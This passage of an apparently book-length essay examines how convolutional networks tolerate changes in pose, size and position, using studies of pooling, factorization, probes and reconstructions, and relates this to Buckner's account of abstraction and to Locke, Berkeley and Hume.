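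Most networks pool over small windows and then apply more filters, so even when the windows don't overlap, a later filter can respond to an eye in one window and a bill in the next. InceptionV1 has pooling layers, yet it learned units that respond to a head with a neck only when the head is on the correct side.

In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018), Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared versions of the VGG network with and without pooling. They warped ImageNet photographs slightly by moving points on a grid by up to 10 pixels in each direction. They defined a layer's sensitivity as the distance between its activations for the original and warped images, divided by the median distance between its activations for two different images. A value of 0 means the warp didn't change the activations, and 1 means it changed them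 as much as replacing the photograph typically would.

Before training, the networks with pooling were less sensitive to warping than those without it. Training made them more sensitive and the others less sensitive, until both kinds had nearly the same pattern of sensitivity across their layers. On CIFAR-10, networks that used five different ways of shrinking the feature maps also differed at first, but those differences had largely disappeared by the end of training.

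Much of the learned stability came from smoother filters, whose neighbouring weights are similar. For example, if a spot of brightness 9 moves one place from the centre of a filter with weights 1, 2, 1, the output falls from 18 to 9. With the less smooth weights −1, 2, −1, it falls from 18 to −9. Ruderman and colleagues created artificial tasks in which each class consisted of warped copies of one handwritten digit. Networks trained on more strongly warped copies learned smoother filters.

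Hinton therefore seems to have been right that pooling can discard too much. But training can compensate for this, so pooling does less harm than his argument suggests and also explains less of a trained network's tolerance. The warping experiments do not settle his larger point about pose, because tolerating a ten-pixel shift is much easier than recognizing an object from its other side.

### Tests of location, scale and rotation

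Karianakis and colleagues tested how well AlexNet and VGG16 tolerate changes in an object's location and scale. They cut each ImageNet photograph into many crops, classified the crops separately and averaged the results. The crops contain nothing that is missing from the whole photograph. If the networks already handled location and scale well, averaging over crops should not have improved on classifying the whole photograph once.

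When a program chose regions likely to contain an object, the top-5 error rate fell from 20.0% to 15.8% for AlexNet and from 13.2% to 8.0% for VGG16. Some of this gain probably has other causes. Averaging several answers tends to cancel errors of any kind, and many photographs contain objects from other classes, which a crop may exclude. Averaging over 150 regularly spaced crops reduced the error rate to 17.6% for AlexNet and 8.9% for VGG16, so most of VGG16's improvement did not depend on finding the object.

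Another of their comparisons is stronger evidence because it used the object's true location. Averaging AlexNet's predictions over eight crop sizes centred on the object gave an error of 14.2%, lower than the error for any single crop size. Averaging could help only because the predictions varied with crop size, even with the object always centred.

Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and deep networks largely agree*, compared different kinds of variation directly. They rendered 3D models of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals on natural backgrounds, with four levels of variation. At the highest level, size and position varied by up to 60% and rotation by up to 90° in either direction. They distinguished rotation in the plane, which tilts the object in the picture, from rotation in depth, which shows another side of it. They then trained a linear classifier to name the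 category from activations in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet or the 19-layer version of VGG.

In their main comparison, they held each of the four factors fixed in turn and varied the other three, since accuracy should be highest when the hardest factor is fixed. At the highest level, accuracy was best without rotation in depth and worst without variation in position. From hardest to easiest, the factors were rotation in depth, scale, rotation in the plane and position. People who saw each picture for 25 milliseconds found the factors difficult in the same order. This fits the mechanisms described above, since convolution and pooling help with position, while rotation in depth brings hidden surfaces into view.

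When only one factor varied, the networks' accuracy was close to 100% at every level, but the test was fairly easy. There were only four broad categories, and the researchers trained the linear classifier on 300 images per category with the same range of variation as the test images. Each category had about 16 object models and the images were divided at random, so most test images probably showed a model that also appeared in the training images in other poses. The result shows that a linear classifier can use the networks' activations to separate the categories despite large changes in pose, but not that the original networks would have named the objects correctly without the extra training.

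### Unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3's own classifications of objects in any pose. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, most of them vehicles, and rendered them on a plain background. The network classified 83.2% of the images with common viewpoints correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs, so its failures in other poses can't simply be due to unrealistic graphics.

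When the team chose the rotation, position and distance at random, the median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. Some of these poses, such as an overturned school bus, are rare but do occur, and the team reproduced several failures with photographs from the internet. Distance explains part of the result, since correct answers were much more common for objects near the camera. Rotation seems to matter a great deal too, because accuracy was far higher for ball-shaped objects, which look similar from every side.

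Alcorn and colleagues also changed one factor at a time. For each object, they took 100 random poses that the network had classified correctly and tried 100 random values of each factor. The table shows the median share of new values that caused an error and the median of the smallest change that did so. Yaw turns the object left or right, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways.

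| Factor | Share of changes causing an error | Smallest change causing an error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance (measured by area in the image) | 81% | 5.4% |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The figure of about 8° is a typical value for the smallest change that caused an error in 100 random attempts, so it does not show that tipping a bus by 8° usually changes its label. Some smaller changes may also have caused errors, and many larger ones did not. The starting poses came from a random search in which correct answers were rare, so many may have been close to the limit of what the network could recognize. A bus in an ordinary side view might tolerate a much larger change.

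Other networks shared these failures. Among poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% and ResNet-50 a median of 99.4%. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may be partly responsible, because people photograph objects in familiar positions. All three networks were trained on ImageNet, so they would share any gap in the poses it covers.

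The team then retrained AlexNet with unusual poses of the 30 objects included. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, so a convolutional network can learn to recognize an object from almost any angle. But on seven other objects from the same classes, the error was still 89.2%. Zhou and colleagues found something similar, but here tolerance failed to carry over even within a class. However, the training set had only one model per class, so AlexNet may have learned how particular vehicles look from different angles instead of how vehicles in general do. More varied models might have given a better result.

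These tests used networks designed between 2012 and 2015, and current models have learned from far more images. The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Lost in Translation* (2024) argues that modern networks still struggle with small, realistic transformations. *SNAP* (2025) tested models on photographs of objects like those in ImageNet, in simple scenes but with varied camera settings. Only two models did about as well as on ImageNet, while the others' accuracy fell by 10% to 50%. Both exceptions were vision transformers trained on images paired with text, though some convolutional networks were competitive. Every model that scored above 80% had at least 200 million parameters and was trained on at least 400 million images. These results suggest that broader training data increases tolerance, but the models trained on more data were also larger, and changing camera settings is a milder test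 than turning an object upside down.

### How much of the second premise survives

If a network names jays correctly across many sizes and poses, its final answer is tolerant to those changes almost by definition. The premise that a trained classifier succeeds by becoming tolerant to nuisance variation is therefore substantial only with a stated range of variation, or a statement of which parts of the network are tolerant. A classifier that mislabels an overturned bus doesn't contradict the premise, which is only about how classifiers succeed.

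The range of variation a network tolerates seems to depend on its training images. Inception-v3 classified most objects correctly in ordinary views but misclassified nearly all of them in random poses, and training on unusual poses of a particular object removed most of the errors for that object. Failures on unusual poses therefore limit the premise but do not refute it. They would be stronger evidence against the claim that networks learn an object's three-dimensional structure and can infer how it looks from a new angle, which the premise does not require.

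Failures after small shifts are a bigger problem for the premise, since a photograph moved by two pixels is hardly outside the range of the training images. They rule out strict invariance and show that a network's tolerance can have gaps even within the range it has learned. Still, the modified VGG-16 lost on average only about 5% of its performance under shifts of up to 50 pixels. That is compatible with the premise if the premise refers to tolerance, as defined here, and not to invariance.

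The limited range also affects the argument's next step, that the class representation has no particular size or pose. In Alcorn and colleagues' tests, correct answers clustered around certain rotations and were more common when the object was close to the camera. A class score with that pattern favours some sizes and poses over others, even if it doesn't single out one. A network trained on ordinary photographs of blue jays might likewise give high scores to perched and flying birds at many distances, but a low score to a jay hanging upside down.

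## What late layers still carry about pose, size and position

A network that gives a perched jay and a flying jay nearly the same score may have handled the difference in pose in one of three ways, according to Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*. It may have discarded pose, so that its late activations no longer vary with it. It may have factorized pose, so that turning the bird moves the activations in directions roughly perpendicular to those that separate the species. Or it may have entangled pose with species, so that turning the bird moves the activations partly towards another species.

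### An example with two numbers

Suppose a late layer has only two units, and the photographs show only blue jays and sparrows. The first unit encodes the species, with 1 for a jay and −1 for a sparrow. The second encodes the pose, from −3 for a bird facing left to 3 for a bird facing right. A jay facing left produces (1, −3), a jay facing right produces (1, 3), and a sparrow facing right produces (−1, 3).

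If a layer represents each image with two numbers, the first can be 1 for a jay and −1 for a sparrow, while the second encodes pose. A class vector of (1, 0) for the jay then gives every jay a score of 1 and every sparrow a score of −1, whatever the pose. This layer factorizes pose, because pose can still be read from the second number but doesn't affect the class score.

The points for two jays facing opposite ways are 6 apart, while those for a jay and a sparrow facing the same way are only 2 apart. A search of the layer for the closest match to a right-facing jay would therefore find a right-facing sparrow before a left-facing jay. But the species are still linearly separable, because every jay has a positive first number and every sparrow has a negative one. A classifier can therefore name the species perfectly even if the activations differ more between poses than between species.

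In a layer that discards pose, the second number is 0 for every photograph, so all jays produce (1, 0) and all sparrows produce (−1, 0). The scores are the same as before, but no method can recover the pose from this layer.

We can entangle class and pose by adding the pose to the first number while also keeping it as the second. A left-facing jay then produces (1 − 3, −3) = (−2, −3), and a right-facing sparrow produces (−1 + 3, 3) = (2, 3). The class vector (1, 0) fails because it gives the sparrow a higher jay score than the jay. A class vector of (1, −1) still works because it subtracts the pose: −2 + 3 = 1 for the jay and 2 − 3 = −1 for the sparrow. But the distance between the two species along the class vector's direction has narrowed from 2 to about 1.4, so random disturbances in the activations would cause more errors. If the layer had kept only the first number, a jay in pose −1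 and a sparrow in pose 1 would both produce 0 and be indistinguishable.

### Measures of invariance and factorization

Lindsey and Issa measure how far a layer discards or factorizes a factor. They change one factor at a time and calculate the variance this causes in the activations, summed over all units. If V is that variance and T is the total variance across all the test images, then

invariance = 1 − V / T.

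For factorization, they need to know which directions the other factors use. They take each scene, average its activations over the different values of the factor in question, and apply principal component analysis to the averages. This method finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. They keep enough directions to account for 90% of the variance. If W is the part of V that lies along these directions, then

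factorization = 1 − W / V.

We can calculate both measures for the two-number layer by assuming that the two species are equally common and that the pose is −3, 0 or 3 equally often. The variance is then 1 for species and 6 for pose. In the table, s is the species and p is the pose.

| Arrangement | Activations | Invariance to pose | Factorization of pose |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Factorized | (s, p) | 0.14 | 1 |
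| Factorized, with pose shrunk | (s, p/10) | 0.94 | 1 |
| Discarded | (s, 0) | 1 | undefined |
| Entangled | (s + p, p) | 0.08 | 0.5 |

In the entangled layer, pose contributes a variance of 6 to each unit, or 12 in all. Half of that variance lies along the direction that separates the species, so the factorization is 0.5. Lindsey and Issa also used a measure based on covariances, which doesn't require a threshold such as 90%. It gives the same values of 1 and 0.5 here and led to similar conclusions in their experiments.

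The row with the shrunken pose shows that a layer can score high on invariance and still carry the pose. Two jays in that layer are never more than 0.6 apart, so members of a species are now nearest neighbours, and the layer looks almost invariant. But multiplying the second number by ten recovers the pose exactly. Long training can similarly shrink each class towards a single point, which is known as neural collapse. In a real layer, noise or rounding might eventually hide such a small signal.

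### What training does to pose and background

To apply the measures to networks, Lindsey and Issa started with 100 scenes, each an object on a natural background. They made ten versions of every scene for each of four factors (background, lighting, camera viewpoint and object pose), which gave 4,000 images. They counted position and size as part of pose, so they rotated objects by up to 90° either way about each axis, moved them around the frame, and enlarged or shrank them by a factor of up to 1.6. To vary camera viewpoint, they used crops that covered between 20% and 100% of the image.

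One study compared the final layers of many trained networks with those of an untrained ResNet-50. Training consistently increased the factorization of object pose, camera viewpoint, background and lighting. The trained networks were usually more invariant to background and lighting than the untrained one, but less invariant to object pose and camera viewpoint.

Pose accounted for a larger share of the variance in the late layers after training than before it, which is not what one would expect if networks recognized objects by gradually erasing pose. One possible explanation is that an untrained network responds to pixels indiscriminately, so a new background, which changes most of the image, affects it much more than turning the object does. A trained network responds more to the object, including its pose.

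The result is limited as evidence about classifiers. Some of the networks had learned without labels, although most shared the ResNet-50 architecture. The factorization score also compares pose with everything else that distinguished the scenes, not just the object's class. High scores are also easier to get in layers with many dimensions, because two random directions there are nearly perpendicular. The untrained ResNet-50 is a useful baseline for this effect but can't rule it out, because training may also change how many dimensions the activations occupy.

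Lindsey and Issa compared identity with other factors more directly, using existing recordings from monkey brains. The recordings came from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, an earlier and a later area of the pathway that supports object recognition. Invariance to non-identity factors and the factorization of identity from them were both greater in the later area.

They then altered the recorded data to see how much factorization mattered. They rotated the average responses to the 64 objects so that the differences between objects lined up with the main directions of variation within each object. This reduced factorization but left invariance unchanged, because the amounts of variation between and within objects stayed the same. A decoder then identified the objects much less accurately, so invariance alone can't explain its accuracy on the original recordings. *Orthogonal neural representations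 support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* also found evidence of factorization in monkey V4, which coded an object's position perpendicularly to several other features of the image.

Factorization seems especially useful when examples are scarce. Lindsey and Issa simulated data with ten binary features and some noise, and tilted the directions of two features towards each other. The two features remained linearly separable, but a classifier trained on only a few examples made more mistakes as their directions became more aligned. The entangled layer has the same weakness, because a classifier has to learn to subtract the pose. The CUB collection has about 30 training photographs per species, which may not be many to learn this from.

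In *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam report that object representations become more tolerant to transformations from lower to higher areas of the human visual system, but less tolerant from lower to higher layers in 14 convolutional networks. They suggest that the networks may group the views of an object by brute force, giving them all one label without preserving the relationships among different objects.

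Such a network might place jays closer to sparrows when the birds are small and closer to gulls when they are large. A linear classifier could still identify all three species at both sizes. Lindsey and Issa's factorization measure doesn't require a change of pose to move every class in the same way, so both findings could be true. If they are, a late layer may let a classifier ignore size even though the arrangement of species changes with size.

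### Why later layers can make pose easier to read

It is tempting to describe pose information as growing from layer to layer, but this can't be literally true. A network computes its activations from the image alone. If p is the pose, x the image and z the activations of some layer, then

I(p; z) ≤ I(p; x),

where I is mutual information, as before. This is the data-processing inequality. It applies between layers too: if one layer computes its activations entirely from another's, it can't contain more information about pose than that layer does. What can increase is how easily a simple method can read the information.

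Two pixels are enough to show the difference. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and we want to know whether the pixels match. No weighted sum of a and b with a threshold gives the right answer in all four cases. Now add a layer with two rectified units,

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a).

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 when the pixels match and 1 when they differ, so a weighted sum now gives the answer. The layer produces (0, 0) both for two dark pixels and for two bright ones, so those cases can no longer be told apart. This reduces the information about the pixels from 2 bits to 1.5, but the layer keeps the one bit about whether they match, in a form that is easier to read.

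A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of a network's activations predicts a property such as an object's size. Researchers freeze the network, collect its activations for many images, fit the weights, and test the predictions on new images.

In monkeys, too, linear readouts recover an object's position, size and pose better from the inferior temporal cortex than from V4. In a layered network model trained to name object categories, the top hidden layer also supports the best readouts of these properties, as well as of category. That layer receives the image only through earlier layers, so it can't have gained information about where the object is. It must have put that information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

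*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) directly compared readouts from the input with readouts from later layers. The rendered scenes showed a red sphere and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved, the renderer adjusted the camera's orientation and focal length to keep the centres of both spheres at the same two pixels. A probe therefore could not read the viewing direction from the spheres' positions in the image, although perspective, shading and shadows still changed with it.

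Ding's eight models were seven transformers and a U-Net, none of them a convolutional classifier. They included image generators, models trained on images alone, and models trained on images with text. A linear probe on the input to each model's first block had an average error between about 11° and 40°, depending on the model, where guessing would give 90°. On a well-chosen later layer, the error was between about 2° and 7°. All the information about direction in the later layer was already present in the image, but the models had made it much easier for a linear probe to read.

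Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, studied what happens to a factor that becomes less prominent by showing vision transformers gratings (striped patterns) at 36 orientations. They measured, among other things, whether gratings with similar orientations produced more similar activations in a layer. In most models this correspondence was strongest in the early or middle layers and then declined. A linear probe still explained over 95% of the variation in orientation at every layer tested in every model, even where orientation no longer organized the layer's activations.

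The shrunken pose in the two-number layer is a simple case of this. Distances there depend mostly on species, but the pose is still readable. However, the test in *IRIS* was easy. The images contained only gratings, and although their phase and spacing varied, the probe had seen every orientation during fitting. The result doesn't show that a probe could read the angle of a jay's body as well from a late layer of a convolutional network when the photograph is full of leaves and branches.

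### Position and the edge of the image

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether absolute position can be read from a small patch of a feature map. Convolution might be expected to prevent this, because it applies the same filters everywhere. The study froze VGG-16 and ResNet-152 after training on ImageNet, then trained a small readout to produce a map of coordinates, such as an image that brightens steadily from left to right. The correct map was the same for every photograph. The readout was a single convolutional layer with a 3×3 filter, so it had to predict the position of each patch from the activations in and around it.

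Islam and colleagues trained a readout to predict a map of horizontal position from a network's features. The correlation between the predicted and correct maps was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG-16, but only 0.01 when they trained the same readout on the photographs themselves. With ResNet-152, the correlation rose to 0.99 on a completely black image. A black image has no objects in it, so the information about position must come from the network.

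They trace it to zero-padding. At the border of an image, part of a filter extends beyond the last pixel, and the network usually fills the missing places with zeros. Take a row of six equally bright pixels, each with the value 5, and a filter that adds three neighbours:

- The first layer gives 10, 15, 15, 15, 15, 10.
- Applying the filter again gives 25, 40, 45, 45, 40, 25.

After one layer, only the end cells differ from the rest, and after two layers, their neighbors differ as well. With enough layers, the effect of the border can reach the middle of the image. The data-processing inequality still holds because the full grid of pixels already contains each pixel's position. The network makes a trace of that position available within small patches.

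This experiment concerns the position of a patch in the frame, not of an object. The readout also combined feature maps from five stages of the network, so the information may not have come from the late ones. Still, the result weakens one reason to think that position must disappear before the class score, which is that global average pooling discards the layout of each feature map. If a feature's activation depends partly on its distance from the border, its average over the map can still differ between a jay at the edge of the frame and one in the centre.

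### Reconstructing photographs from late layers

Probes only test for properties chosen in advance. Another approach is to reconstruct the whole photograph from a layer's activations and see what the reconstruction preserves. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do this for AlexNet. They gave it the activations of one layer and adjusted its weights to minimize the squared pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the original photograph.

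The best strategy under this measure is to average all the natural images that could have led to the activations, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the activations are equally compatible with a bright spot in the left pixel, [9, 0], and in the right pixel, [0, 9]. Guessing one of them gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 162 the other half, or 81 on average. The blurred answer [4.5, 4.5] always gives 40.5. So if a layer had completely lost the position of a jay, the reconstruction would smear the jay across everywhere it might have been.

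The reconstructions kept the colours and rough positions of objects even from the last layer, which has only one number for each of the 1,000 classes. They were blurry, and the error roughly doubled from the last convolutional layer to the first of the three fully connected layers that follow it. Dosovitskiy and Brox still concluded that the late layers are much less invariant to colour and pose than one might expect, given that the network's task doesn't require those layers to preserve either.

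AlexNet had still lost a good deal of detail. When its own weights were also trained to make reconstruction as accurate as possible, with the layer sizes unchanged, the reconstructions from higher layers became much better. Those layers therefore had room for more detail than they normally contain, and the improvement gives an estimate of how much AlexNet loses because it is trained for classification rather than reconstruction.

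Some details in a reconstruction may come from the second network rather than the layer, because that network also learns what photographs usually look like. When Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed images from older features computed from greyscale pictures, the grass, sky and trees often still had the right colours. A blue back on a reconstructed jay could similarly be a guess based on the species. An off-centre jay in the right place would be harder to explain this way, since the position of a bird in the frame depends little on its species.

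Mahendran and Vedaldi had earlier obtained different results from the same kind of network by searching for an image whose activations matched those of the original photograph (*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, 2014). Their reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognizable but grew fuzzier with depth, and some visual elements were identifiable even from the last layer. According to Dosovitskiy and Brox, however, these images lost colour and position completely in the higher layers.

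The two methods minimize different errors, which may explain the disagreement. If moving a jay across the frame changes the late activations only slightly, then an image with the jay in the wrong place already matches them well, and moving it would improve the match very little. A network trained to minimize pixel errors can reduce them a lot by using the same slight change, because a misplaced jay makes many pixels wrong. Dosovitskiy and Brox's result is therefore better evidence that the information exists, while Mahendran and Vedaldi's suggests that it accounts for little of the variation in those layers.

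*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) describes a later method that produced much clearer pictures from AlexNet's higher layers without averaging over the possible images. These pictures don't necessarily reveal more about what the layers encode, because a sharp picture must show specific details, such as the exact angle of a wing, even if the activations don't determine them. The blur in the earlier reconstructions gave at least a rough indication of which details were undetermined.

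### What a linear probe does not show

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of a layer's activations can recover the information, but not that the network uses it. In the two-number layer that factorizes pose, a probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the pose perfectly, while the class score has weights (1, 0) and so doesn't depend on pose.

A layer may contain information that a probe fails to recover. For example, a linear probe would fail to tell whether two pixels match, even though their values determine the answer. A more flexible probe might succeed, but it may do so by computing something the network never computes.

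A probe can also succeed by using a property that correlates with the one being tested. Suppose 90% of the woodpeckers in a collection are upright and 90% of the ducks are horizontal. A probe could then predict posture with 90% accuracy from a layer that encodes only species. To test for posture itself, researchers would have to check whether the probe can distinguish upright woodpeckers from horizontal ones, or use images in which species and posture vary independently.

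Ding's spheres raise a similar problem, because simple geometry was enough to decode viewing direction accurately near the camera positions used for fitting. A small network given only measurements of the spheres and their shadows had an error of about 2° there, matching the best of the eight vision models. At camera positions well outside the original range, its error rose to 63°, while probes on seven of the eight vision models had errors between about 6° and 8°. This is better evidence that the models organize viewing direction in a general way. But Ding notes that image cues that change the same way in every scene could produce a similar result, and with scanned household objects the models no longer had a single code for direction across scenes.

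To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. In the factorized layer, setting the second number to 0 leaves every species score unchanged, so the classifier doesn't use the pose. In the entangled layer, the class vector (1, −1) also gives scores that don't vary with pose, but setting the second number to 0 changes the left-facing jay's score from 1 to −2, so the jay is misclassified. This classifier uses the pose to cancel its effect on the score. A class score that doesn't vary with a nuisance factor may therefore still depend on information about it, and a probe can't distinguish the two cases.

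Ding ran this kind of test on PixArt-α, a transformer that generates images. In one of the model's earlier blocks, a two-dimensional plane of the activations encoded the viewing direction. Ding removed this information by replacing the activations' coordinates in that plane with their average. The error of probes for viewing direction rose from about 7° to 37° at the next block and from 7° to 13° at the last block. Removing at least as much variance along other directions in activation space had little effect on the probes. Later blocks therefore depended on the plane for much of their information about viewing direction, though some of it reached them by other routes.

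These activations carried the viewing direction to later layers, but changing the plane did not control the viewpoint of the generated picture. When Ding set the plane to a direction 90° or 180° from the original, the generated view moved by at most 7°. The edit instead altered the spheres' material, their shadows and the floor's texture. Ding's explanation is that the edit affected only the parts of the activations corresponding to the spheres, while the evidence for the viewpoint was spread across the floor, shadows and background.

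## In what sense the representation is abstract

Late layers keep a good deal of information about pose and position, so the absence of those details can't be what makes a network's representation of the blue jay abstract. John Locke raised a similar puzzle in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), where he asked what idea a person has when thinking about triangles in general. Every triangle we see has particular sides and angles, but the general idea has to cover all of them. Locke wrote that it must therefore be neither equilateral, nor scalene, nor any other single kind, "but all and none of these at once".

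George Berkeley objected in 1710 that nobody can form an abstract idea of a triangle, because a mental image of a triangle must have a particular shape, and no shape is both equilateral and scalene. He also questioned whether children must combine "numberless inconsistencies" before they can talk about their sugar-plums and rattles. The fourth premise of the argument about networks, that a picture of a bird must show it at a particular size and in a particular pose, applies Berkeley's point to birds.

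Berkeley and David Hume proposed instead that we reason about one particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. Someone proving a theorem this way draws a triangle and uses the fact that it has three sides, but not their lengths. Buckner argues that this proposal doesn't explain how we know that the proof relied only on relevant features, or how we produce examples varied enough to represent the whole class. Hume attributed the selection of suitable ideas to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul", hence Buckner's title, *Empiricism without Magic*.

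### A region instead of an image

Buckner agrees with Berkeley that an image can't have inconsistent properties, but he denies that Locke's general idea has to be an image. He identifies the general idea of a triangle with a region of a space in which each dimension stands for a feature that an animal or a network can detect. Everything the animal or network sees is a point in this space, and points close together look alike to it. This is a coherent reading of "all and none", because the region contains points for equilateral and scalene triangles without being either, much as the range from 150 to 190 cm contains many heights without being a height.

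The region is useful only if it contains triangles and little else, which is not the case in raw pixel space. If a jay turns its head, its image traces a curve through pixel space, and if its size also varies, the curve widens into a sheet. Neuroscientists call the set of responses that one object produces in this way an object manifold. The sheets for different birds are tangled together because a change of pose can alter the pixels more than a change of species does. DiCarlo and Cox (2007) named this problem "object tangling" in *Untangling invariant object recognition*. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* compares solving it to separating knotted shoelaces.

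One number is enough to show how a network can untangle two classes. Suppose a unit's value is −2 for a jay facing left, 2 for a jay facing right, and 0 for a sparrow facing either way. The sparrow lies between the two jays, so no single threshold separates the species. Two rectified units,

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x),

turn the left-facing jay into (0, 2), the right-facing jay into (2, 0) and the sparrow into (0, 0). The sum h₁ + h₂ is now 2 for both jays and 0 for the sparrow, and a threshold of 1 separates them. The jays began twice as far from each other as from the sparrow, and on the final measure they coincide.

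For Buckner, members of a class need only lie closer to one another than to members of other classes, without coinciding. In his example, front and back views of a cat should end up closer together than front views of a cat and a dog. Similarly, triangles need only lie closer to one another than to squares with the same side length and rotation. Stretching, shearing and rotating can turn any triangle into any other, so a system that undid all such changes would make triangles indistinguishable, which is more than recognition requires.

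He therefore defines one format as more abstract than another, for a given set of classification tasks, if it better tolerates the nuisance variation that makes those tasks difficult. Abstraction is then a matter of degree and depends on the task, since a nuisance for one task may be the target of another. Two formats may also have no clear order, for example if one tolerates rotation better and the other tolerates changes in size better.

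Read literally, the definition implies that a layer giving the same activations for every image is the most abstract layer possible, because it tolerates all variation. This would be an odd result. Comparing the variation within a class with the difference between classes avoids it, since such a layer has no difference between classes. Buckner presumably intends a comparison like this, because he requires the regions for different classes to be separable.

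### Subtraction, examples and invariance

The oldest account of abstraction is that we form a general idea, such as that of a triangle, by leaving out whatever varies among the instances. But we must identify a feature before we can leave it out. For example, representing a triangle as three lines and three corners requires a detector for lines in general, and lines also vary in length, position and orientation, so the same problem recurs on a smaller scale. Similarly, ignoring the angle of a jay's wing requires some way of finding the wing in the picture.

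Buckner's solution is to alternate between detecting features and discarding detail. A layer detects simple features, pooling drops some detail about exactly how each one appeared, and the next layer detects combinations of what remains, so no single layer has to detect a wing directly from the pixels. He attributes more to pooling than the evidence supports, since Ruderman and colleagues found that networks without it learn much the same tolerance to small deformations. This weakens his account of the mechanism, but the definition does not depend on which operation produces the tolerance.

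In Berkeley and Hume's approach, one example represents the class, so no general idea is needed. Buckner keeps a role for this approach because particular examples are useful in reasoning. He thinks a system with the right transformations could generate such examples, which would provide a mechanism where Hume appealed to magic.

Strict invariance fits mathematics better than everyday categories. The number of birds in a flock is the same in whatever order we count them, and this helps to explain what a number is. Everyday categories rarely have such a property. Chairs differ in their legs, backs and materials, and there is probably no visible feature that they all share exactly. Buckner therefore replaces perfect invariance with tolerance to several kinds of variation. He leaves open whether a convolutional network could learn the mathematical cases unaided, because recognizing a number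 regardless of order involves every possible rearrangement of a set, and it is unclear how convolution and pooling could test them all.

### Running the path backwards

If a layer places each jay at its own point within the jay region, that point might be enough to recover the bird's pose and size. Buckner suggests that a system could then reverse its transformations to get from the abstract format back to a particular image. It could also start from a new point in the region and produce an image of a jay it had never seen.

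The untangled jays show when this is possible. The pair (h₁, h₂) still differs between a left-facing jay and a right-facing one, and subtracting h₂ from h₁ restores the original number. After the network adds h₁ and h₂, both jays give 2, so the direction cannot be recovered from the sum.

Buckner concedes that real classifiers take such steps. Max-pooling discards some information about how a feature appeared, and simple attempts to reverse a network produce characteristic errors, such as a chequerboard pattern. One remedy is to infer the missing detail from assumptions about what images usually look like, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar contrast. Another is to train additional layers to generate the image.

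Both remedies replace lost information with a plausible guess. This is enough for Hume's purpose, since someone who wants an example of a jay can accept any realistic jay, but not for recovering the bird in a particular photograph. Buckner also writes that an image's point in a late layer appears to contain more information about nuisance factors than anyone can recover from the raw input. Taken literally, this would violate the data-processing inequality. The experiments support the weaker claim that later layers can make this information easier to read.

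His main example of generation is a network that Dosovitskiy, Springenberg and Brox trained in 2015 to draw chairs from many angles, including chairs partway between two known designs. This is weak evidence about classifiers, because the network learned to draw from a description that already specified the chair's type and viewpoint. It shows that a convolutional network can turn a compact description into an image, but not that a classifier's own processing can be reversed.

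Gatys, Ecker and Bethge developed a method for redrawing photographs in the style of a painting, using a network trained only to recognize objects. They took the content of a photograph from the activations in a higher layer and the style of a painting from correlations among the filters in several layers. They then combined the two in one image, such as a row of buildings in the manner of Van Gogh. The network must have kept enough information about layout and brushwork to produce such an image, although neither affects the correct label.

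### Separating factors and carrying a distinction over

Bengio, Courville and Vincent also connect abstraction with insensitivity to local changes in the input, but they recommend separating the factors behind an image instead of dropping them. They argue that people who train a network often can't tell in advance which factors later tasks will require, so it is safer to discard as little as practical. For example, a layer that represented a bird's species, pose and size separately could be used both to name the bird and to track which way it is flying.

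Neuroscientists use "abstract" in a geometric sense, which Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, adopt for artificial networks. They measure whether the difference between two classes points in the same direction under different conditions. For birds, take the average activations of left-facing jays and subtract those of left-facing sparrows to get a vector u. Do the same for right-facing birds to get a vector v. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them,

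α = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

The score matters because it predicts whether a readout learned under one condition works under another. Suppose we fit a probe to left-facing birds and test it on right-facing ones, after moving its threshold to the midpoint between the two species in the new pose. If the scores follow a bell curve, the error rate is approximately

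Φ(−α ‖v‖ / 2σ),

where σ is the spread of the scores within a species and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the species are four times as far apart as this spread, the error is about 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5 and 50%, no better than guessing, for α = 0.

Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets on rendered scenes of an object that had one of two shapes and one of two colours, while its size and orientation and the colours of the floor and walls varied at random. The distinction between the shapes became more consistent across colours in deeper layers, and networks with more layers had higher consistency scores in their last layer. But perfect consistency doesn't seem to be the normal result. In another convolutional network, the consistency score rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

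### Where the definitions disagree

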